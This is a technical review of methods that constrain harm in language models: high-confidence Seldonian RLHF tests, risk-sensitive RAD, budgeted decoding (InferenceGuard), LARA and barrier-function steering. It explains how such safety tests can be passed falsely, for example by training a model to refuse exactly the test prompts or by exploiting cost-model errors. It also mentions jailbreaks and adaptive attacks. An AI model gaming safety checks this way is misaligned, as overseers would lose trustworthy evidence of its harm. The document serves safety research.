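With too little data, no procedure can both find a useful model and meet this requirement. Thomas and colleagues therefore let the procedure return "No Solution Found" (NSF), which counts as meeting the limit. A procedure that always returned NSF would satisfy the guarantee without ever returning a model, so a designer also has to make NSF rare.

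The designer can choose almost any g. In one demonstration, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams and required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05. In another, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, and g was the increase in low blood sugar compared with the current dosing policy. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

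### From split data to a verdict

HC-RLHF has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a smaller test set. In the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, these had 72,000 and 4,000 prompts.
2. Train a candidate model to be helpful, under a limit stricter than the real one.
3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts, score its answers with the cost model, and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost.
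4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the real limit. Otherwise return NSF.

The stricter limit in step 2 is

(mean cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the real limit, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces it. The factor K is

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of test prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.3 for δ = 0.1). If B is 128, or 32 responses on each of four processors, and n is 4,000, K is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 2, training must then bring the mean cost a full unit below the limit, although the test itself needs a margin of only 0.04.

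The margin is large because training repeatedly evaluates the model on the same prompts, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. *SNPL* (2025) describes the same problem with split data in general. When the data are noisy and there are many candidates, a policy that seems safe on one part often fails on the other.

The upper bound in step 3 is

U = (mean cost) + t × (standard deviation) / √n.

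Suppose the limit is 0, the candidate's mean cost on the test prompts is −0.2, the standard deviation is 2 and δ is 0.05, so that t is about 1.65. The bounds are

1,000 prompts: −0.2 + 1.65 × 2/√1,000 ≈ −0.10

200 prompts: −0.2 + 1.65 × 2/√200 ≈ +0.03.

The procedure returns the model when tested with 1,000 prompts but returns NSF with 200, although the measured cost is the same. NSF may therefore mean only that the test used too few prompts. A model with a true average cost of −0.2 would pass about 94 per cent of tests with 1,000 prompts, but only 41 per cent of tests with 200.

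(In the published algorithm, the test compares the average cost with 0 and omits τ. That is correct when τ is 0. For any other limit, the developer has to subtract τ from each cost first.)

After an NSF, the developer may go back to the base model. In the diabetes example, going back to the current policy was safe by definition, because g compared each new policy with the current one. HC-RLHF instead limits the cost itself, so the base model may also exceed the limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes a related restriction. A Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model trained by another algorithm.

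The guarantee also limits only the share of all runs that release a bad model. The share of released models that are bad can be much higher. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs produce a candidate just over the limit, and the other 10 produce candidates comfortably within it. About 5 per cent of the bad candidates, or 50, pass by luck, and the 10 good ones pass too. Only 5 per cent of runs release a bad model, as the guarantee requires, but five in six of the released models are bad. A pass is strong evidence that a model is within the limit only if there was already some reason to expect good candidates.

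### The normal approximation

The bound U is exact only if the average of the test costs follows a bell curve. Averages of many independent numbers usually come close to one, but rare, severe harms can make the approximation poor. Suppose each response costs −0.02, except for one in 1,000, which costs 30. The true average is about +0.01, so the model exceeds a limit of 0. About 37 per cent of tests with 1,000 prompts would contain none of the costly responses. In those tests the measured standard deviation would be zero and the model would pass, although the test was meant to wrongly pass a model only 5 per cent of the time. Real cost scores vary much more between ordinary responses, so the approximation is probably far better with 4,000 prompts than in this example.

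Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It requires only independent costs between two known values a and b, and gives the bound

U = (mean cost) + (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The drawback is a much wider margin. If costs lie between −10 and 10, the earlier example with 1,000 prompts has an upper bound of about +0.57, and the model fails. It would need about 15,000 prompts to pass, compared with about 270 under the t-test. A neural network's scores also have no natural maximum, so the developer would have to cap them, and a cap hides how bad the worst responses are.

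Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on an approximation such as the t-test's, and their software, the Seldonian Toolkit, uses the same term. They accept such algorithms as practical, since medical researchers also use the t-test, but they warn against calling an algorithm Seldonian simply by assuming that the averages are normally distributed. The main theorem about HC-RLHF relies on that assumption, although Thomas is a co-author. With the t-test, the stated δ is best read as an approximate failure rate.

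### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran the procedure 30 times on resampled data sets of 1,000 examples. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out data set. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would be just enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. But the resampled data sets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The experiment also does not show that the test would reject an unsafe candidate, because it never rejected any.

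Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Both methods met the first three limits, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The researchers ran one trial at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate failure rates. HC-RLHF's stricter training limit could explain the whole difference. A developer using Safe RLHF could also aim for −10 to reach −9, but the experiment did not test this.

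For helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT-4-class model compared responses to 100 new prompts:

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With 100 prompts, the differences in helpfulness are too large to be explained by chance, while those in harmlessness are borderline. Oddly, the method with the stricter limit was also more helpful. A likely reason is that HC-RLHF used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit.

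### What a pass certifies

Passing the test supports only the claim that the average score from a learned cost model is probably within the limit on prompts like those tested.

The test therefore does not prevent the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues found in Safe RLHF, where harmless responses offset harmful ones. The earlier model with 10 harmful responses in every 100 has a mean cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2.7. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its mean cost is about −0.03, so it passes. The stricter training limit would have ruled this model out, but it would have allowed a model with 90 responses at a cost of −5 and 10 at a cost of 8. In the experiments, 1 to 3 per cent of HC-RLHF's responses had a cost above zero.

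Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a cost limit of 0 has no fixed relation to what people consider harmful.

Training and testing also use the same cost model, so testing on new prompts can show whether the candidate has overfit to the training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. These mistakes can matter a great deal, since GPT-4 rated far fewer of Safe RLHF's responses safe than the cost model did. More test prompts would make the estimate of the average score more precise without making the score a more accurate measure of actual harm.

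*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to account for this. A more trusted procedure, such as a panel of human reviewers, scores a separate sample, and the tester corrects for the difference between those scores and the automatic ones. Every candidate needs its own sample, because an update can change an agent's style and so change how closely the automatic scores match the trusted ones. The guarantee is only as reliable as the trusted procedure, and Lonkar has supported the method with proofs and a simulation but has not yet tested it on a real agent. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses a similar problem for rewards, with a method that gives high-confidence guarantees of performance when the true reward is unknown and only human preferences are available.

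Finally, the guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Suppose a model averages −4 on ordinary prompts and +6 on attempts to extract harmful content. If 5 per cent of the test prompts are such attempts, its overall average is −3.5. That average exceeds a limit of 0 once the attempts make up more than 40 per cent of prompts, and for a user who sends only such attempts it is +6. Chittepu and colleagues mention that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, but leave both problems to future work.

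### Testing again after a failure

A developer whose model fails will usually want to change it and try again. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If 20 candidates are all just over the limit, and each takes a fresh test with δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Dividing δ by 20 brings this back below 5 per cent, but each test then needs more prompts. Lonkar's framework is for agents that keep rewriting their own prompts, memory or tools, so the number of candidates has no fixed limit. Each candidate is tested on a fresh sample, and the error probabilities allowed for all the tests add up to no more than 5 per cent. The first test could be allowed half of that, the second a quarter, and so on. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Lonkar uses, the tenth candidate would then need about 3.3 times as many prompts as a single test at 5 per cent.

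Reusing the same test prompts can be much worse, because what the developer learns about the prompts may influence later candidates. In the extreme case, a developer could train a model to refuse exactly the 4,000 test prompts, and it would pass even if it responded harmfully to every other prompt.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the damage from reusing test data depends on how much information earlier results reveal. If they reveal k bits, the developer can have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, each of which could lead to a different candidate model. The chance of a false pass can therefore grow from δ to as much as 2ᵏδ. If δ is 5 per cent, ten bits raise this limit above 100 per cent, so the test no longer guarantees anything.

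Their argument also suggests a simple precaution, which is to tell the developer only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Before the twentieth test, the only possible history is 19 failures, so the results cannot have guided the choice of the twentieth candidate. Dividing δ by 20 is then enough for up to 20 tests, even if they all use the same prompts. This no longer works if the developer sees the average cost or reads the responses that failed, which most people would want to do to fix the model.

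Dwork and colleagues' more flexible remedy compares results on the training and test data. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that, and if they differ, the analyst receives a deliberately noisy figure. This lets the analyst ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal a difference.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

In 2026 members of the same group published RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), the method that compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a model's responses do not exceed, so that Q(0.9) is the cost at the edge of the worst tenth. RAD requires

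∫ w(q) · max( Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) express how much each part of the distribution matters. Equal weights count every improvement equally. Putting all the weight on q above 0.9 limits attention to the worst tenth, whose average cost is known as CVaR.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by this integral minus a matching integral for the places where the new model is worse. Meeting the condition therefore guarantees an improvement of κ only if the new model is nowhere worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect the second integral to approach zero by the end of training.

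They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven choices of weights, with κ = 10. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Weights | Safe, by the cost model | HarmBench: RAD less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
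| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Near q = 0.9 only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Rising, power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Rising, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

The cost model classified 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Five of the seven versions did better and two did worse. On HarmBench, the power and exponential weights had the clearest advantage. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

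The CVaR version had lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of responses, but it achieved only about 92 per cent of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost and earned less reward in direct comparisons. Safe RLHF would therefore do better under a limit on average cost. Such a limit doesn't separately restrict the worst responses, so someone who cares most about those might still prefer the CVaR version.

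RAD has no held-out test, so it provides no high-confidence guarantee. But the Seldonian framework does not require g to be an average cost, so a developer could set g to the fraction of responses that people judge harmful, minus 1 per cent. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.05, a model would pass if at most 29 responses were harmful, and this calculation needs no normal approximation. The model with 10 harmful responses in every 100 would produce about 400 harmful responses and fail.

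## A harm budget tracked while a language model writes

A limit on average harm lets a language model offset harmful responses with very harmless ones, and a statistical test of the average has the same weakness. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that gives each response its own harm budget and tracks how much remains as the model writes. The method doesn't change the model's weights. A separate program samples many possible continuations of the text so far and favours the most helpful ones that are still within budget.

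### The remaining budget

InferenceGuard treats writing as a CMDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action adds a token. The model earns a reward for helpfulness only when the response is complete, but a cost model can score the harm in a partial response. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) proposed adding the remaining budget to the state so that an agent can consider it in every decision. Ji and colleagues adapted this idea to language models.

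The remaining budget z starts at the limit d. After a step that costs c, it becomes

z′ = (z − c) / γ.

The division by γ allows for discounting. With γ = 0.999, the value Ji and colleagues used to train part of the system, a cost of 1 at the 128th token counts as only 0.88 against the original budget. With γ = 1, the rule is plain subtraction. Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 1 and the program adds text in blocks:

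| Block | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, option A | 4 | 1 |
| 3, option B | 6 | −1 |

Option B may be much more helpful than option A, with an expected reward of 9 against 5. But B would use up the harm budget, and the program replaces the reward of any continuation that does so with a very large penalty, such as −1,000, so it chooses A. The next block must then use less than 1 unit of the harm budget.

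The budget limits the total harm in a response, so length also affects whether the response exceeds it. Forty slightly dubious sentences scored at 0.3 each add up to 12 and exceed the budget, while one dangerous sentence scored at 8 stays within it. In the experiments, ARGS, a competing method that chooses one token at a time, often stayed within budget by writing very short answers of little use.

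### Why costs must not be negative

If costs are never negative, a response that exceeds its budget can never get back under it, so the program can reject a continuation as soon as z falls to zero.

This rule would fail if costs could be negative. A response with costs of 12 and then −5 has a total of 7, which is within the limit, but the program would reject it after the first step. A response could also begin with bland text at a cost of −5, which raises the remaining budget to 15, then add harmful instructions at a cost of 14 and finish with 1 left. Peng and colleagues found this safety compensation in Safe RLHF, but here it happens within a single response.

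Ji and colleagues consider non-negative costs a natural assumption for language models. However, they used the cost model from Safe RLHF, which gives harmless text a negative score. They report average costs for InferenceGuard between −0.63 and −2.96, so some of those costs must have been negative. They do not say whether the program sets negative scores to zero before it updates the budget.

### From the average to every response

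The mathematical version of InferenceGuard makes the penalty for going over budget infinite. It still maximises an average score, but if even one response in a million went over budget, the average would be minus infinity. A policy with a finite average score must therefore stay within budget with probability one.

This is almost the whole proof of the almost-sure guarantee. The theorem states that if some policy is optimal for the penalised problem and its average score is finite, that policy stays within budget almost surely and earns as much reward as any policy that does. It depends on several conditions:

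- Costs are never negative.
- The program follows the optimal policy and not just a good one.
- Staying within budget is possible, since otherwise no policy has a finite score.
- The language model's internal state contains everything needed to predict costs and later text, because part of the system works from that state.

The guarantee also requires technical conditions, such as bounded rewards for any finite penalty. It applies to harm as the cost model measures it, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether it holds for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training.

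### How often responses stayed within budget

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard with a budget of 10 on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test examples. They used Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, a version of Alpaca already trained with Safe RLHF.

They compared it with two simpler kinds of search. Best-of-N selection has the model write N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search builds responses in blocks and keeps the most promising partial ones at each stage. They ran each method once with a fixed weight of 5 on cost and once with the budget rule.

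| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: within budget | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, fixed weight | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best of 200, budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, fixed weight | 50.19% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.35% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
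| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The budget rule improved both safety and reward in every pair. A fixed weight keeps favouring less harmful responses even among those already well within budget, which reduces helpfulness unnecessarily.

The result for Beaver is impressive, but the same cost model guided the search and scored the outcome. A program that picks from 128 continuations tends to pick ones that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. Ji and colleagues report no check by an independent judge.

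### Why one response in eleven went over budget

On Alpaca, about 9 per cent of responses exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the theorem, under which an optimal policy almost never exceeds the limit, because the program doesn't follow the optimal policy.

The most important difference is that the optimal policy takes every possible response into account, whereas the program samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If 5 per cent of the model's continuations are acceptable, 128 independent samples will almost always include one, but if only 1 per cent are, they will include none 28 per cent of the time. Beaver writes acceptable text far more often than Alpaca, so the same search succeeds more often with Beaver.

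Some prompts are much harder than others. Best-of-N with the budget rule went over budget on 40 per cent of prompts with 200 attempts, and still on 34 per cent with 500. For roughly a third of the prompts, Alpaca probably writes an acceptable response less than once in several hundred attempts. If it had a 29 per cent chance of an acceptable response on every prompt, 200 attempts would practically always produce one. InferenceGuard does better than best-of-N because it can steer a response block by block.

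When all 128 continuations fail, the program tries once more, this time blocking the model from reusing any token in the position it had in a failed continuation. This forces variety, but it can also rule out ordinary words, which may be why one published refusal contains the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". If the second attempt also fails, the program accepts the over-budget text and continues. If costs are non-negative, the response can't get back within budget after that.

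A developer could close much of this gap by having the program return a prepared refusal. An acceptable response presumably exists for nearly every prompt, since the model could always decline, but the search doesn't always find one. *Safety Game* (2025) describes methods that choose between answering and abstaining, or between a helpful model and a more conservative one. *C-SafeGen* (2026) splits a response into claims, checks each with a guard model, and can backtrack when a claim fails. Every claim has to pass, so a harmless claim cannot offset a harmful one.

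The finite penalty probably matters less, because any penalty score below the lowest possible reward ranks every response within budget above every response over it. Ji and colleagues do not report the value they used. When every continuation is over budget, a fixed penalty gives the same score to one that is 1 over and one that is 50 over, so the program cannot pick out the less harmful one.

The learned critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, is another source of error. It uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the response will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. It was trained on five responses per training prompt, all written without search, so its predictions may be inaccurate for text that the search has steered. Its errors can lead the program to drop a good continuation or keep a bad one. For finished responses, the program uses the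 actual remaining budget. Adding the critic raised the rate on Alpaca from 88.14 to 91.04 per cent, so on balance it narrowed the gap.

### One multiplier for a frozen model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, also leaves the language model's weights unchanged but returns to a limit on average cost. Its method, LARA, computes a single Lagrange multiplier λ before deployment and then scores responses by R − λC.

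For a fixed λ, a KL penalty of strength β again gives a single best policy, which reweights the model's original responses. As λ rises, the average cost of this policy never increases. LARA can therefore find the right λ by binary search, testing the midpoint of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer. The search can reweight the same sample of responses for each λ, so it needs no new text.

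In the experiments, that sample contained 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. In case the sample was unrepresentative, the researchers resampled it 10,000 times and used a λ near the top of the resulting range. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes 20 responses and the program returns the one with the highest R − λC.

The researchers tested a range of limits on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
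|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | |

LARA met every achievable limit. At a limit of −4.50, helpfulness had only about 5 per cent of the total weight, and at −5.00 no multiplier was large enough to meet the limit. A developer learns this during calibration, before any user receives a response. In the main experiments, the limit was −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because Qwen's initial costs were higher. These limits therefore reflect what each model could achieve, not a common standard of acceptable harm.

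The researchers claim that λ has an exact interpretation when a program chooses among complete responses, but is only a heuristic when it guides the choice of each token. Choosing the next token exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation, which is intractable. Token-by-token methods score the partial text instead.

Even for complete responses, the calculation is exact only for the reweighted policy. Best-of-20 picks the candidate with the highest score, without using β. The researchers warn that using fewer candidates than in calibration would make λ too aggressive.

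They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct value as the sample grows, but the bound is very loose, so the experiments are much better evidence, as with CPO. For example, if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β and the largest λ considered are both 1, and each prompt has 20 responses, one term in the bound allows an error of about 345 in an average cost that cannot exceed 1.

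Among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, best-of-20 with LARA had the best trade-off between reward and cost, as measured by separate reward and cost models on 1,024 test prompts. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. The methods that choose token by token were less helpful than the starting model.

GPT-4o mini's ratings of the best-of-20 responses were almost the same with λ at 0, at the calibrated 0.6 and at a much stricter 2.0. The researchers point out that its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models), so it may not separate the two qualities well. It is also possible that a higher λ improves the cost model's scores without making responses much less harmful.

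### The cost of computing

InferenceGuard with the critic took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, about 65 times as long as the model alone, and 39 seconds on Beaver, about 33 times as long. At the Alpaca rate, a million responses would take roughly 820 days of computing instead of 13.

LARA's resampling and binary searches together took about two minutes, not counting the time to write and score the 40,000 calibration responses. The researchers do not report a time per response. In Ji and colleagues' tests, best-of-N selection took 0.29 seconds per candidate on Alpaca. At that rate, 20 candidates would take about 6 seconds.

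LARA therefore probably takes much less computation to run, but it limits only the average. A developer could also apply a separate limit to each of the 20 candidates and return a refusal when none meets it. This would add almost no computing time, but on Alpaca it would produce many refusals, since even 500 candidates often included no acceptable response.

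## Text generation corrected by a barrier function

InferenceGuard rejects text that would bring a response's accumulated harm to its limit, but it doesn't slow the accumulation before that point. A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach a boundary, so corrections begin early and become stronger as the boundary gets closer. Engineers developed the technique for robots and cars. Since 2024 several groups have applied it to language models, using a learned score for toxicity or harm in place of the distance to an obstacle.

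### A robot approaching a wall

The designer defines safety with a function h of the system's state x, where h(x) ≥ 0 for safe states and h(x) < 0 for unsafe ones. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays within the safe states if and only if h is not decreasing at the boundary. A controller that used only this condition would let a robot drive at full speed until it touched a wall. Some later methods did not allow h to decrease anywhere, which would prevent the robot from moving towards the wall at all.

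The condition now in use lies between these extremes. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed it with cars in mind. In its simplest form it is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all.

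Suppose a wall stands at position 1 and the robot's motor sets its speed u directly. Then h = 1 − x, ẋ = u and ḣ = −u, and with α = 1 the condition becomes

u ≤ 1 − x.

If the robot's intended speed is 1, the controller allows it at x = 0, cuts it to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and cuts it to 0.2 at x = 0.8. The robot keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it. The controller would leave an intended speed of 0.1 at x = 0.8 unchanged, because it always makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

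With several motors, the controller chooses, among the actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the intended action by squared distance. A computer can solve this problem many times a second, and with a single barrier and no limits on the motors, a formula gives the answer. Ames and colleagues describe a cruise control that keeps a car at least a fixed number of seconds behind the one in front, and a two-legged robot that must place its feet on stepping stones.

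Forward invariance, the guarantee that the robot never leaves the safe set, follows only under several conditions:

- **The robot starts inside the set.** If it starts outside, the condition only drives it back. At x = 1.3 the highest permitted speed is −0.3.
- **The designer knows how the robot moves.** Suppose a slope that the model omits adds 0.1 to the robot's speed. The robot then settles at x = 1.1, inside the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays within a somewhat larger set.
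- **The available actions are strong enough.** A car that can no longer stop before a wall has no safe action left. Designers can allow for this by defining h as the smallest clearance the car would have if it braked as hard as possible from now on, which is negative for such a car.
- **The action affects ḣ directly.** A driver controls acceleration, which changes the distance to the wall only after it has changed the speed. Such systems need a second-order condition that also takes the speed of approach into account.
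- **The controller acts continuously.** If the robot at x = 0.8 held its permitted speed of 0.2 for two units of time, it would reach x = 1.2.

The function h must also be smooth, with a non-zero slope at the boundary, and the controller's corrections must not change abruptly from one state to the next.

### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Before the model picks a token, a filter appends each likely candidate to the text and scores the result. It permits only tokens that satisfy

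h(text with the token) ≥ γ h(text so far), where γ = 1 − α.

If the present score is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, the next score must be at least 0.2. The filter assigns zero probability to any token that would bring the score below 0.2 and rescales the remaining probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, measured by KL divergence.

The filter can compute the next state exactly, without the model of motion that the robot's controller needed, because the next state is the current text plus one token. If the score starts at zero or above and some token is always permitted, the score never becomes negative. Unlike a shield, the filter does not check in advance for positions where no token is permitted.

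The experiments concern sentiment, not harm. A classifier gives each text scores for being positive, neutral and negative, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The extended version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), uses 50 openings of Reddit comments, selected because Llama 3 8B tended to continue them in a way that was not positive. GPT-5-mini rated the generated texts from 0 to 1.

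| Filter | Blocked tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

With γ = 0, the filter is a blocklist that rejects any token that would make the score negative. Values of γ up to 0.8 gave almost the same positiveness, so slowing the approach to the boundary added little here. In the 2024 experiment, which used one opening sentence, the barrier filter blocked fewer tokens than the blocklist (138 or 162 per text, against 210). On the 50 Reddit openings, two of the four intermediate settings blocked fewer tokens than the blocklist and two blocked more.

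With γ = 1, the filter does not allow the score to fall. The judge rated the texts generated with this setting much more positive, but one of them ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". That text met the filter's condition exactly, although hardly anyone would want it.

The classifier also learned from complete texts, whereas the filter applies it to fragments. The filter may therefore reject a sentence such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at its third word. To address this, a second version samples blocks of three tokens and scores only the finished block. With two candidates per step, none of its texts failed to be positive, compared with 30 per cent for a method that picks the better of two blocks. This result follows from the procedure, which keeps sampling until enough blocks pass and could in principle never stop. With five candidates, the simpler method also had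 no failures, but it took more than twice as long.

### Steering a token inside the network

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers (a vector) and updates these vectors in a series of layers. It predicts the next token from the last token's final vector. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) treat progress through the layers as time, so that each vector follows a smooth path, much as a moving robot does. A classifier scores the toxicity of the text that the last vector would produce, and h is a fixed threshold minus that score.

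Their controller places one extra token before the prompt and steers only that token's vector. Attention, the mechanism through which the tokens' vectors influence one another, passes the effect on to the last token. The control changes the velocity of the first vector, whose position then changes the velocity of the last one, so the controller needs a second-order condition, as the driver does. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) groups the proposal with CBF-LLM as a way of aligning a model at the time of use, without further training.

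Silvestre and colleagues conclude that nearly any smooth toxicity score can serve as a barrier function for "almost every" choice of the transformer's attention weights. The score must not be flat at the boundary of the safe set or just outside it, because a flat score gives the controller no direction to push in.

The "almost every" guarantee is weaker than it seems. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that the underlying result holds for each state separately, and that the exceptional weights may differ from state to state. By analogy, for any given number x, almost every number w differs from x, but every w equals some x. A particular trained model may therefore have states in which the controller has no influence, and a developer would have to check for them.

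The transformer also runs through all its layers again for every new token. The theorem covers a run that starts inside the safe set, but it does not show that the next run, which begins with a longer text, also starts there.

Silvestre and colleagues argue that suitable corrections exist, but they do not yet offer a working filter. They ran no experiments and left the design of the controller to others.

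### Barriers learned from activations

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a filter that works on real models. It reads the model's activations (the vectors inside the network) at layer 20 and changes them when they look unsafe.

To train the barriers, Tran and colleagues collected the model's responses to harmful requests and had a classifier label each response safe or unsafe. Every token received the label of its whole response, so a few hundred requests produced about 2.75 million labelled activation vectors per model. This labelling is coarse, because the harmless opening words of a harmful response also count as unsafe.

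Four small neural networks b₁ to b₄ then learned to separate the two groups. For an activation vector v, training reduces

Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(v)) if v is safe, and

max(0, minₖ bₖ(v) + ε) if v is unsafe.

A safe vector should satisfy all four barrier constraints, and an unsafe one should violate at least one by a margin ε.

While the model writes, the program treats the change in activations since the previous token, vₜ − vₜ₋₁, as the intended movement. If any barrier is negative at vₜ, the program replaces this movement with the closest movement u that satisfies

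∇b(vₜ) · u + α b(vₜ) ≥ 0,

where ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. This is the robot's condition, with ∇b · u in the role of ḣ. The model continues from vₜ₋₁ + u.

Suppose b was −0.2 at the previous token, would now be −0.5, and α is 0.1. The movement from the previous token to this one must raise b by at least 0.05, so if b is nearly linear over this short step, the corrected value is about −0.15. That is better than −0.5 but still outside the safe set. If b had instead risen from −1 to −0.5, the condition would already hold and the program would change nothing. The correction therefore controls the direction in which the activations move, but it does not ensure that every token's activations end up in the safe set.

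Solving for several barriers at once is slow, because the vectors have more than a thousand components. BarrierSteer merges the barriers into one:

B(v) = −(1/κ) ln( Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(v)) ).

B is close to the smallest bₖ but never exceeds it, so B ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is satisfied. With κ = 100, two barriers at 0.5 and 0.01 give B = 0.01. Two barriers at 0.005 give B = −0.002 although both are satisfied, so the merged barrier is slightly too strict when several barriers are close to zero. With a single barrier, a formula gives the smallest correction, so the program doesn't need to search for it.

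Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four families of models. The table gives the results as percentages, without and with BarrierSteer. "Familiar attacks" are harmful requests that were not in the barriers' training data but used the same nine kinds of adversarial prompting. "Tailored attacks" adapt to the defended model.

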